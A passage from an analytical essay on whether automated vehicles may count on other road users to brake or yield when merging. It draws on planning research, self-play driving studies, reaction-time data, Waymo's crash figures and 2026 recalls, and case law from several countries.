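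In *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) use a classifier fitted to recorded traffic to estimate the chance that another driver will yield to a merging car. Its inputs are the cars' speeds and positions, including the merging car's own speed and sideways position, so the merging car's movements can change the estimate. The classifier is part of a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for planning when something important is hidden, in this case whether the other driver is willing to yield. The software simulates possible futures up to 10 s ahead and chooses a new action every second.

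The planner turns the classifier's output into a yes-or-no prediction. If the output is above 0.85, it predicts that the driver will certainly yield. Otherwise it predicts that the driver will ignore the merging car and keep following the car in front. When a driver is 86 per cent likely to yield, the planner therefore treats the 14 per cent chance that they won't as zero. This seems to matter, because the planner's penalty is 1,000,000 points for a collision and 10,000 for each second in the wrong lane, so ten seconds of waiting counts as much as a 10 per cent chance of a collision. But the planner replans every second, so it can often correct a wrong prediction before anyone crashes.

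The planner merged successfully in 497 of 500 simulated trials. The simulated drivers followed the same type of model as the planner's predictions, which made them unusually easy to predict. With a standard driver model that the researchers hadn't fitted to the data, the planner succeeded in only 437 trials. It found a collision-free path in 190 of 200 situations from real traffic.

### Who leads and who follows?

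Liu, Li and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in terms of roles. A driver who intends to proceed is a leader, and one who will make room is a follower. The merging car doesn't know which it faces, so it compares the driver's movements with what each type would do and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts by giving each role a probability of 50 per cent, and that followers slow down at a given moment with probability 0.8 and leaders with 0.2. If the driver slows down, the estimated probability that this is a follower rises to 80 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 94 per cent.

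The controller then compares 162 possible paths for the merging car and predicts each driver's reaction from a set of 81. The designer sets the acceptable probability of breaking a safety limit, and the controller searches only among paths that meet it. The calculation therefore includes the uncertainty that Li and colleagues leave out. Some paths abort the lane change partway through, so the car can return to its own lane if a supposed follower turns out to be a leader.

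In tests with recorded traffic from US Highway 101, a Los Angeles motorway, the controller merged safely in 97.5 per cent of cases. But the recorded cars follow the same paths whatever the merging car does, so the tests don't show whether anyone would have braked for it. Merging is harder in these tests than in real traffic where a driver would have made room, and easier where the recorded driver had already made room for someone else.

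### Bold drivers and cautious drivers

Drivers also differ in how much risk they will accept. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, observe a driver for 5 s, score how aggressively they speed, overtake and weave, and convert the score into a risk parameter θ. Their planner then assumes that the driver minimises

(1/θ) log E[exp(θΨ)],

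where Ψ is the cost of what happens and E stands for the average over possible outcomes. A positive θ gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and a negative θ plays them down.

Suppose a driver who refuses to yield has a 10 per cent chance of losing 10 points and otherwise loses nothing, for an average loss of 1 point. A cautious driver with θ = 0.5 treats the gamble as a certain loss of 5.5 points, while a bold one with θ = −0.5 treats it as a loss of 0.2. If yielding means losing 2 points, the cautious driver yields and the bold one doesn't.

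The planner yields to aggressive drivers and keeps further away from them. In a user study, 26 of 27 people could tell which of two simulated cars was the aggressive one. This suggests the parameter captures something people recognise, but it doesn't show that a driver who weaves through traffic for 5 seconds will refuse to brake at the next merge.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, put this kind of sorting to direct use. Their car can yield or merge, and the driver on the main road can yield or accelerate. Instead of assuming that both sides find the best response at once, the planner lets each drift towards whichever action pays better. If p is the probability that the car yields, it changes at the rate

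dp/dt = p(1 − p)(E_yield − E_merge),

where the two E terms are the average payoffs of yielding and merging. The planner acts on the combination of choices at which this drift settles.

The payoffs depend on how much a driver cares about speed compared with comfort, which the car can't observe directly. It therefore accelerates and observes how the driver responds. If the driver does something the planner didn't predict, the planner discards the values that led to the wrong prediction and uses the middle of the remaining range. In one simulation, the car accelerated after about 2 s, and half a second later the driver behind accelerated too, refusing to let it in. The car then merged in front of the next driver back, who was more conservative. When every driver was aggressive, the car kept slowing down until it could merge.

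In 100 simulated tests, this planner had no collisions. A leader-follower planner had one, a planner using Nash equilibrium had none, and another game-based planner had six. These results don't show which of the best three is safest, since a planner with a true collision rate of 3 per cent would still complete 100 tests without a collision about one time in 20. This planner also caused less jerk, meaning fewer sudden changes of acceleration. Liu, Guo and colleagues treat such measurements as signs of social acceptance, but the other drivers were all computer models, and no people were asked for their views.

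The simulation distinguished drivers by how closely they followed the car in front. Aggressive drivers kept about 1 s behind and conservative ones about 2 s, the minimum that The Highway Code advises on fast roads. The planner therefore tends to put the burden of avoiding a collision on drivers who follow the Code's advice rather than on those who tailgate.

### Learning among copies

An engineer can avoid writing a model of other drivers by using self-play, in which software learns by interacting with copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example for driving, a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One neural network with six million parameters controls every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulator. It learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that turn out better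 than expected. Each road user gains points for reaching its goal and loses points for faults such as colliding or running a red light.

The designers vary the weights on these rewards at random, so some road users are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Each road user can see the positions and speeds of those nearby but not their goals or reward weights. The network therefore has to act without being told whether the driver behind will yield.

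A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It costs less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked the network's progress at a roadblock that forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they had begun to merge, though those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, they all got through reliably.

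The trained network beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any human driving. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged five of these to be both avoidable and the network's fault. When it drove among copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

These results don't show how it would do among human drivers. In two of the benchmarks, the scenarios came from real traffic, but variants of the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other vehicles. This formula sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the car in front, so the car brakes when another merges ahead of it. It doesn't account for drivers being distracted or angry.

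### What does a self-trained driver expect of strangers?

A network trained this way has no setting for the probability that someone will yield. It learns what to expect from others by driving among copies of itself, so it treats a stranger as another copy with unknown goals and preferences. Random rewards give the copies different preferences, and noise in their observations makes their driving imperfect. But because they all learned to drive together, they can settle on conventions that work only when everyone shares them.

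*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how well self-play transfers to human traffic. The researchers used self-play to train a simple driving system, which gained a point for reaching its goal and lost one for a collision or leaving the road. They then tested it among recordings of human drivers. Because recorded drivers cannot brake or otherwise react, this comes close to the test for reliance. The system caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenarios, and some of its cars drove through narrow gaps where more cautious ones would have waited.

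Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the figure to 0.7 per cent, and three hours cut it to 0.6. The researchers first trained a network τ to imitate the human drivers. During self-play, they then penalised the new network π by

λ D_KL(τ ‖ π),

which grows as π makes the imitator's likely actions less likely. If the imitator would wait with probability 0.9 and π waits with probability 0.3, D_KL is 0.79. If π waits with probability 0.8, it is only 0.04. λ sets how heavily this counts against the other rewards.

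Alongside this improvement, the share of scenarios in which the car left the road rose from 0.6 per cent to more than 1 per cent. The 2.1 per cent also does not apply to GIGAFLOW, whose designers used more detailed rewards and a wider range of driving styles. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a design closer to GIGAFLOW's to train smaller networks on a map of Tartu, in Estonia. Their results were much worse than GIGAFLOW's, though the networks also had much less practice.

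Sisask and colleagues trained cars through self-play with no penalty for driving past a stop sign, because they wanted the cars to stop only when they had to give way. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, there was nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent the car yielded, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had largely learned to yield to other cars without learning the rule, so a driver who relied on them to obey the sign would sometimes be wrong.

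The cars also got stuck when they pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic. Both sides braked, and neither moved again to clear the way. The benchmark ran the oncoming vehicle on different software, so the car couldn't count on it to resolve the situation as a copy of the car's own software might have.

Human data may help with such mismatches, but researchers disagree about how much to use. *SPACeR* (2025) describes rewarding the network for resembling a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation ties a network to the driving in the recordings and limits what it can discover for itself. The recordings also come from particular places. Cornelisse and colleagues used data from American cities, and a car trained on that data might overestimate or underestimate how readily drivers in Tartu make room.

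## Do people react the way the machine expects?

A planner that merges in front of another driver relies on that driver to notice and brake in time. Attentive drivers usually do, but how quickly they react depends on what they expected. Some people can't react at all, and for others reacting is a heavy burden.

### Why there is no standard reaction time

In experiments where the car in front brakes, drivers' average reaction time ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 s across studies. Differences in following distance, measured in seconds, account for 88 per cent of that variation. Engineers, however, have often treated reaction time as a fixed property of the driver. One influential set of values allows about 0.7 s for an event the driver expects, 1.25 s for an unexpected but common one, such as brake lights, and 1.5 s for a sudden intrusion.

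It is also hard to say when to start measuring a driver's reaction time. A driver who follows another car towards a red light expects to see its brake lights and may already be slowing down. A driver on a main road may watch a car approach from a side street for several seconds, with no reason to brake until it becomes clear that the car won't stop.

Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed measuring a driver's response time from the first surprising evidence of a conflict. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises the idea and defines surprise as a violation of what someone expected. Evidence then builds up until the driver is convinced enough to brake or swerve, so people respond quickly when a conflict develops quickly.

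The Waymo researchers tested this on recordings from a US study in which more than 3,000 people drove instrumented cars for up to a year. They picked out 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was alert and looking ahead. For each one, they marked the first surprising evidence (T1) and the moment when the car in front was clearly getting closer (T2), which they defined as its image growing by 0.05 radians per second. The line that fitted best was

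response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × (T2 − T1).

A driver responds in about 0.6 s if the danger is obvious at once, and about half a second later for every second the danger takes to become obvious. This relationship accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation between the 36 events, so individual drivers can be much faster or slower.

The formula comes from cases where the car ahead braked or stood still, so it is only a rough guide to merging. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide cuts in, the driver behind is closing at 5 m/s, and timing starts when the car enters the lane. The car's image reaches the threshold rate of growth when the gap has shrunk to 13.4 m.

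| Gap when the car cuts in | Estimated response time | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.8 s | 11 m | 1.1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.25 s | 14 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.2 s | 19 m | 0.7 m/s² |

The driver responds later to the more distant car but still has more room and can brake more gently. A planner that used 1.25 s at every distance would overestimate the driver's reaction time at 15 m and underestimate it at 30 m.

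The theory also implies that people react late when they trust others to follow the rules. Suppose a car that has to give way approaches a junction at 12 m/s. It can still brake to a stop at a comfortable 3 m/s² until it is 24 m away, so a driver on the main road has no reason to be surprised until 2 s before it enters the junction. A reputation for caution could have the same effect. People who are used to automated cars waiting for them may take longer to realise that one is pulling out.

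The 36 events leave out many of the drivers who create residual risk. The researchers started with 60 events and discarded a third of them because the driver had looked away (14), was drowsy (one), or didn't respond (five). They wanted a benchmark for attentive drivers, and inattentive ones are much rarer in ordinary traffic than among crashes and near-crashes. But a planner that took its reaction times from this formula would make no allowance for anyone looking at a phone.

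### Who gives way when two people merge?

In *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024) studied how two human drivers merge. The two drivers in each of nine pairs sat at separate screens and watched both cars from above, on roads that joined into one. They could accelerate and brake but not steer. The cars travelled at about 10 m/s, and if neither driver changed speed, they would collide about 5 s after the drivers took control.

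Neither driver had the right of way. The researchers told the drivers to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision, and made both wait 20 seconds if they crashed. Each pair drove ten times under each of 11 starting conditions. These varied which car would be up to 4 m ahead at the merge point and which was up to 0.8 m/s faster.

Position and speed mostly determined which car went first. In five of the ten unequal set-ups, the same car went first in every run that didn't end in a collision, whoever was driving. The car on course to reach the merge point ahead of the other usually went first. If both were due to arrive together, the slower one usually went first, because it was closer to the merge point when the drivers took control. When neither car had an advantage, drivers took longest to resolve the conflict, and each car went first about half the time.

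Siebinga and colleagues therefore warn against calling drivers rude or courteous only because they went first or gave way. This is a problem for planners that sort drivers into aggressive and conservative types, because a driver who yields may just have been further back. The researchers acknowledge that position may matter less on real roads, where traffic rules also influence who goes first.

In most runs, both drivers acted at once, one speeding up and the other slowing down. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink measured how far each driver departed from the initial speed to see how the pair shared the adjustment. In some pairs, both contributed about equally. In one pair, the driver on the left did most of the adjusting while the driver on the right barely changed speed. In another, both always adjusted, but whoever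 was behind tended to do more.

The researchers suggest that each driver tolerates a certain risk of collision and acts when the perceived risk exceeds that threshold. In a computer model built on this idea, the drivers in equal pairs had similar thresholds and those in unequal pairs had different ones. The researchers chose the thresholds to fit the same runs, so this match is weak evidence for the explanation. If the explanation is correct, whoever becomes uncomfortable first has to avoid the collision, and an automated car with a high threshold could leave nervous drivers to do most of the avoiding.

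The pairs collided in 28 of 990 runs, or about one in 35, although both people were watching and trying to avoid it. Real crashes are far rarer, because a real crash is much worse than a 20-second wait. The participants were also young, averaging 25, and most knew their partner.

The drivers also chose an acceleration and held it until something prompted them to reconsider, which challenges planners that assume a best response. A driver like this may ignore a small change in another car's plan, then react suddenly to the next one. Siebinga's 2024 thesis, *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, also checked a driver model against recordings from a German motorway. The model came from inverse reinforcement learning, the method Sadigh used, and it matched real driving poorly. In similar situations behind a slow vehicle, some drivers braked by different amounts and others changed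 lane.

People may also drive differently around automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an automated car. The experimenters thought people were exploiting its defensive driving. Two other studies also found that people followed automated cars more closely. At 15 m/s, a driver who follows 1 s behind instead of 1.5 s has 7.5 m less room to brake. An automated car that learned what to expect from how people drive around each other could therefore overestimate how easily the driver behind can respond.

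### People who cannot get out of the way

A blind pedestrian can't see a car's image grow as it approaches, which is the cue Waymo's formula uses, and may not hear a slow electric car. A small child may see the car without understanding what it is about to do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions that US investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. The crash doesn't show that the software had counted on the child to stop.

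A wheelchair user may understand the danger and have nowhere to go. Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, described this in a 2019 essay for Bloomberg CityLab. She was crossing a busy street when she found a delivery robot stopped on the ramp to the pavement. Traffic was about to move, so she had to force her wheelchair up the kerb beside the robot.

The robot had stopped, which is usually the safe thing to do. Most pedestrians could have stepped around it, but it was blocking her only easy way out of the road. Although one person's account can't establish how common this is, it shows that tests with people who can walk may miss a serious danger.

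Drivers can also get boxed in. The 15 m merge is safe if the driver behind, closing at 5 m/s, reacts within 1.5 s and brakes at 3 m/s². Now suppose a lorry is following so closely that the driver can't safely brake harder than 1.5 m/s². The required gap becomes

5 × 1.5 + 5²/(2 × 1.5) = 15.8 m,

and the same merge is unsafe, even though the driver is alert and the brakes work. The merging car would have to check the vehicle behind the driver as well as the driver.

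Other people can respond, but they suffer for it. A pedestrian with arthritis may hurry out of a car's way and then be in pain for the rest of the day. Traffic law often requires extra care around vulnerable people, but a car can provide it only if it recognises that they are vulnerable, and it can't see that someone is deaf.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco, once known for extreme caution, were driving quite differently by late 2025. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupted traffic, and that the change was necessary to expand in such a busy city.

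Some road users liked the result. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, had avoided taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now found them as agile as a human Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars uncomfortably closely. Others were less happy. Marc Schreiber was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it on a pedestrian crossing. Sophia Yen followed two Waymos through a tunnel and saw them change lanes at the same time, which she had never seen anyone do there.

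Few of these incidents clearly involve relying on others to adapt. Schreiber was already past the car, so he could have kept walking without harm, although he might have been in danger if he had turned back. Yen didn't report having to brake. Another car made an illegal U-turn, but that needn't have forced anyone to react. The clearest candidate is a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. If it was another driver's turn, that driver had to wait.

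Bindley's examples show that people noticed a change, but not how often the cars made others brake. Ludwick declined to discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking. He said the cars respect the rules, but the rules can conflict. For instance, a car stuck behind a delivery lorry may have to cross a double yellow line to avoid blocking the street.

### When a stopped car blocks the road

A car that stays stopped also makes other people adapt. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a lane for five minutes on a street that carries ten cars a minute. It holds up 50 cars for an average of two and a half minutes each, or about two hours in total. A merge that delays one driver by 5 seconds would have to happen 1,500 times to cause the same total delay. Ludwick's concern about passive cars is therefore reasonable, at least for traffic as a whole.

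In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests had caused delays.

These delays still don't justify every assertive manoeuvre. A blocked road mainly delays many people, while a tight merge can put one person at risk of injury. Better remote assistance, or software that pulls the vehicle over before requesting help, could also reduce blockages without taking space from anyone.

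### Who hits whom?

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. They read the companies' crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. The rates below are per million miles and exclude freeways. The rear-end figures cover only two-vehicle crashes.

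| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Was hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Single-vehicle crash | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |

If Waymo's cars avoided crashes by braking so abruptly that others ran into them, they should be hit from behind more often than human drivers. They were hit 13 times in about 50 million miles, while human drivers would have been hit about 22 times over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 65 per cent lower than the human rate to 3 per cent higher. The difference from human drivers is much clearer for crashes in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle from behind, which happened only twice.

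The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a self-driving car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. The overall difference was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent, than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, but that figure is based on few miles of driving.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern across all US operators over the same years. It looked at rear-end crashes serious enough to cause an injury, set off an airbag or require a tow. Automated vehicles hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times they were hit, whereas human-driven vehicles hit others as often as they are hit. This ratio doesn't show how often either kind of crash happens, and it would also fall if abrupt braking led more people to run into automated cars. Jang found no sign of this, because automated cars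 were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind. That is only partly reassuring, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit.

In other kinds of crash, automated cars were stationary far more often than human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated car was stationary 65 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. This resembles passive safety in robots. The figures don't show whether a car had been waiting in traffic for minutes or had stopped where the other driver had no time to react.

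Both studies' comparisons with human drivers end in 2024, before Bindley reported the more assertive driving. Waymo's newer figures (2026) cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. Its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury, regardless of fault. When Bindley wrote, the company reported a 91 per cent reduction in serious crashes. A large increase in such crashes after the change would probably have made the reduction smaller. But both figures combine years, cities and types of crash, so they could hide a modest increase in merging crashes.

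### The freeway ban and recalls of 2026

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order followed two incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too, and it had already stopped freeway rides in California once that year.

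Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The remedy was a software update, and Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the taxis stayed in service. An earlier recall followed similar incidents, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

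These failures were dangerous partly because road workers rely on the closure. Someone working behind cones doesn't expect a car and may have their back to it, so they would probably react late or not at all. But the cars had failed to obey a closure or a police officer. The order and the recalls don't show them merging into tight gaps and relying on other drivers to brake, so they aren't evidence that assertive merging causes crashes.

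Crash counts alone would take a long time to settle that question. Suppose the change had made other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 50 per cent more often. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, a study would need about 300 million miles before the change and another 300 million after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Counts of rear-end crashes into Waymo's cars may also miss some of the harm, because they leave out cases where a driver brakes for a merging Waymo and a third car hits that driver.

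Hard braking is much more common than crashes, so studying it could give an answer sooner. Researchers would need to know how large a gap each car merged into, how soon the driver behind braked and how hard. They could then compare merges on the same roads before and after each software change, and compare both with merges by human drivers. Similar records for pedestrians would show who stopped, hurried or stepped back, though someone would have to ask disabled people what difficulty this caused them. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, which would let researchers match crashes to software changes. Waymo's cars already track the vehicles around them, so the company could study braking now, but outsiders can check the results only if it publishes the data.

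## When does the law let a driver count on others?

Drivers rely on strangers to obey traffic rules, and courts have long accepted this. But courts mainly protect people who expected others to meet their existing duties. A driver who creates an emergency and expects someone else to resolve it gets much less protection.

### The common-law rule

The classic statement on when drivers may count on others comes from *Toronto Railway Company v King and Another* (1908), a Privy Council case about a fatal collision with a Toronto tram. The Privy Council, in London, was then Canada's highest court of appeal. One argument against the claim was that the person who died had no right to assume the tram would slow down. Lord Atkinson asked why not, since its driver had a duty to slow down. He wrote that "traffic in the streets would be impossible" unless each driver more or less assumed that the others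 would follow the rules. Judges of the Supreme Court of Canada quoted the passage in *British Columbia Electric Railway Company Limited v. Farrer* (1955).

Suppose a driver with a green light cannot see into the cross street until 10 m before the junction. A driver who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 5 m/s² would have to slow to about 22 km/h to stop in time for anyone who ran the red light. If everyone did this at every green light, traffic would move very slowly.

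California judges give juries a modern version of the rule. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 411. Reliance on Good Conduct of Others* (2025), people may expect others to take reasonable care and obey the law, unless they know, or should know, that the others won't. Because the exception includes what drivers should know, they can't keep this protection by not looking.

In the 15 m merge, the rule mostly helps the driver behind. Before the merge, that driver may assume that cars in the next lane will stay there until they have room, and needn't slow down for each one. Once a car crosses the line, the driver can see that the assumption was wrong and must respond.

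A merging driver can also use the rule, for instance if they leave ample room for traffic at the speed limit and a car comes round a bend at 160 km/h. A driver defending a 15 m gap would need the bolder argument that reasonable care includes braking for a car that cuts in, so they had a right to expect the other driver to brake.

The argument has some force, because the driver behind does have to try to avoid a collision. But the Judicial Council of California also cites cases that undermine it. In *Malone v. Perryman* (1964), the court denied the rule's protection to anyone "not exercising ordinary care". In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Co.* (1983), the court held that if someone is negligent because of what a third person might do, they remain liable when that person does it. A passenger in the rear car could use this against the merging driver. The merge is dangerous mainly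 because the driver behind may brake late, so late braking would be a poor excuse for merging. If the driver behind sues and nothing suggests they were careless, the judge shouldn't give the jury the instruction.

### Drivers who cannot respond in time

New Mexico's jury instruction on the *Right to assume driver will obey the law* (NMOneSource) covers the other driver's ability as well as their willingness. Drivers lose that right if they see, or should have seen, that the other driver "is unable to avoid a collision". So a merging driver who can see a lorry close behind the rear car has no right to assume that the rear driver will avoid a collision, however alert that driver is.

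New York courts take into account how little time a driver had to react. *A driver who has the right-of-way is entitled to anticipate other drivers* (Freeman, 2023) summarises *Smith v Trail*, in which a driver entered a junction on a green light and another driver turned left in front of him. The appeals court held that a driver with the right of way who has "only seconds to react" is not partly to blame for failing to avoid the collision. It ruled for the driver with the green light without a trial, because the turning driver had offered no evidence that the other driver had time to do anything.

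In the merge, the driver behind has 3 seconds before impact, which is enough for an attentive person to react. A New York court might therefore ask what that driver was doing during that time. Older courts often used the doctrine of last clear chance to decide the separate question of whether a careless response should reduce what the merging driver pays.

### Common mistakes

English judges took a stricter view in *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson*, reported in 1949. According to Commercial Motor's *L.T.E. Loses Lords Appeal on Crossings*, a bus injured Annie Upson as she crossed Baker Street while the traffic lights were in the bus's favour. Pedestrian Law Scotland's *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* adds that a stationary vehicle had hidden her and the bus from each other.

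Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, had thought the bus driver could assume that pedestrians would use common sense and wait. Several judges in the House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed. Lord Uthwatt wrote that drivers needn't anticipate every kind of folly, but can't ignore "the teachings of experience as to the form those follies commonly take". The bus driver had admitted knowing that Londoners often crossed against the lights, and Lord du Parcq thought this admission was enough to support a finding of negligence.

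Lord Uthwatt said that he didn't need to decide whether there was negligence, because the case also depended on a regulation about crossings. Lord Porter explained that the regulation required a driver to be able to stop before the crossing until he could see that it was clear. A peer later read this explanation out in Parliament, as recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 06 April 1949 vol 161 cc1023-38* (1949), and complained that the bus driver was in breach even though nobody had accused him of speeding.

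Looking away from the road is also a common folly. The 15 m gap is long enough if the merging driver may assume a reaction within 1.5 s, but too short if they must allow for 2.5 s. So whether the merge was careful can depend on which of the two legal approaches applies.

The Canadian judges in *Farrer* considered both approaches. Ernest Farrer was waiting to cross a street in Vancouver when he saw a bus at a stop about 9 m before the junction. When the pedestrian signal changed to "Walk", he stepped out without looking at the bus again, and it hit him. The bus driver hadn't checked the lights since leaving the stop and had entered the junction at the end of the yellow light or on red.

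Four of the five judges put 20 per cent of the fault on Farrer, because he would have seen the bus if he had glanced again. Justice Rand agreed with the English judges' opinions in *Upson*. Justice Locke preferred Lord Atkinson's rule where it conflicted with *Upson*, but still thought Farrer should have looked.

Justice Cartwright would have found Farrer not at fault, and he saw no conflict between the earlier cases. The Toronto tram driver had broken an express rule. In London, no law prohibited pedestrians from crossing against the lights, so the bus driver was relying on their good sense. Drivers have better grounds for relying on others to obey an express rule than to show good sense, though Cartwright thought they must take reasonable care even then.

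This distinction works against the merging driver. No express rule requires drivers on a motorway to keep a space free for anyone who might cut in, so the merging driver relies on the other driver's good sense. Farrer lost a fifth of his damages for not looking twice, even though he had a signal in his favour.

### The trust principle

Courts in Austria, Germany and Switzerland call their version of the rule the trust principle. Austria's traffic code requires constant caution and mutual consideration, but lets road users trust that others will obey the traffic rules (JUSLINE, *§ 3 StVO 1960*, 1960). Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1994), treats this as a limit on the duty of care. A driver who relies on others within that limit takes a "permitted risk" and isn't negligent even if someone gets hurt.

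The principle has three main exceptions. First, it helps only people who have taken the care that traffic safety demands of them, as the OGH (1962) put it. A merging driver who breaks the rule on changing lanes therefore can't invoke it.

A driver also can't count on others once he sees, or should see, that someone else is making a mistake, according to *Principle of Trust*, a guide by the Austrian law firm Harlander & Partner. Under another OGH ruling (1962), drivers must assume the more dangerous explanation when in doubt. If the driver behind is weaving, the merging driver should assume inattention rather than a gust of wind.

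The last exception protects people who may not be able to follow the rules. Austrian drivers may not rely on children, blind people with a white stick or yellow armband, or people with an obvious physical impairment. The same goes for anyone whose behaviour clearly shows that they can't understand the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. Drivers must slow down and be ready to brake so that they don't endanger these people.

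The OGH (1970) applied this to children walking along the edge of a road. Drivers had to slow almost to walking pace, and 40 km/h was too fast. A driver who reacts in 1 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 21 m to stop from 40 km/h, but just over 2 m from 7 km/h. The OGH (1974) limited the exception to places where drivers should expect children on the road.

German courts developed the principle themselves, with similar exceptions. Germany's traffic code requires drivers to avoid any danger to children, older people and people who need help. It also forbids lane changes unless the driver can rule out endangering anyone, which would be hard to do in the 15 m merge. Someone with priority may give it up, but others may count on this only after reaching an understanding with that person, so a merging driver can't simply assume that the driver behind will yield.

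German law can also require drivers to be generous. Where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in one at a time, just before the road narrows. A driver who merges there relies on a rule that both drivers know.

Swiss courts derive the principle from the general duty not to obstruct or endanger others who use the road properly. The Swiss traffic act requires special care around children, the frail and the elderly, and whenever there are signs that someone will behave incorrectly.

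### How much braking may a merging driver cause?

Austrian law comes closest to measuring how much others must do to avoid a collision. Under a provision reproduced by JUSLINE, drivers who have to yield may not force those with priority to brake abruptly or swerve. The Supreme Court (OGH, 1983) applied this to drivers who join moving traffic from places such as driveways and petrol stations. They can expect a driver with priority to slow down slightly, but until they reach that driver's speed, they must not make the driver brake abruptly or swerve.

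"Abruptly" covers more than an emergency stop. The Landesverwaltungsgericht Niederösterreich, a regional administrative court, held in *RS Lvwg 2018/1/4 LVwG-S-3290/001-2016* (2018) that even "medium service braking", a moderate use of the ordinary brakes, counts as abrupt.

Suppose a court applied the same standard to the motorway merge. If the driver behind starts braking after 1.5 s, a gentle 1.7 m/s² is enough. But that driver also has to slow from 90 to 72 km/h, and it is doubtful that losing a fifth of one's speed counts as slight. The merging driver could solve much of this by accelerating. At 1.5 m/s², the merging car would match the other car's speed after 3.3 s with 6.7 m still between them, even if the driver behind did nothing. That driver would then only have to ease off to restore a safe distance.

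The standard is objective. According to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH, 2020), a driver can violate it even if the person with priority never braked, which is often why the two collided. A tribunal in Styria (UVS Steiermark, 1995) held that a slow reaction by the person with priority doesn't excuse the violation. So a merging driver who left too little room can't escape a penalty by showing that a driver who reacted faster would have stopped.

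### People the first mover cannot see

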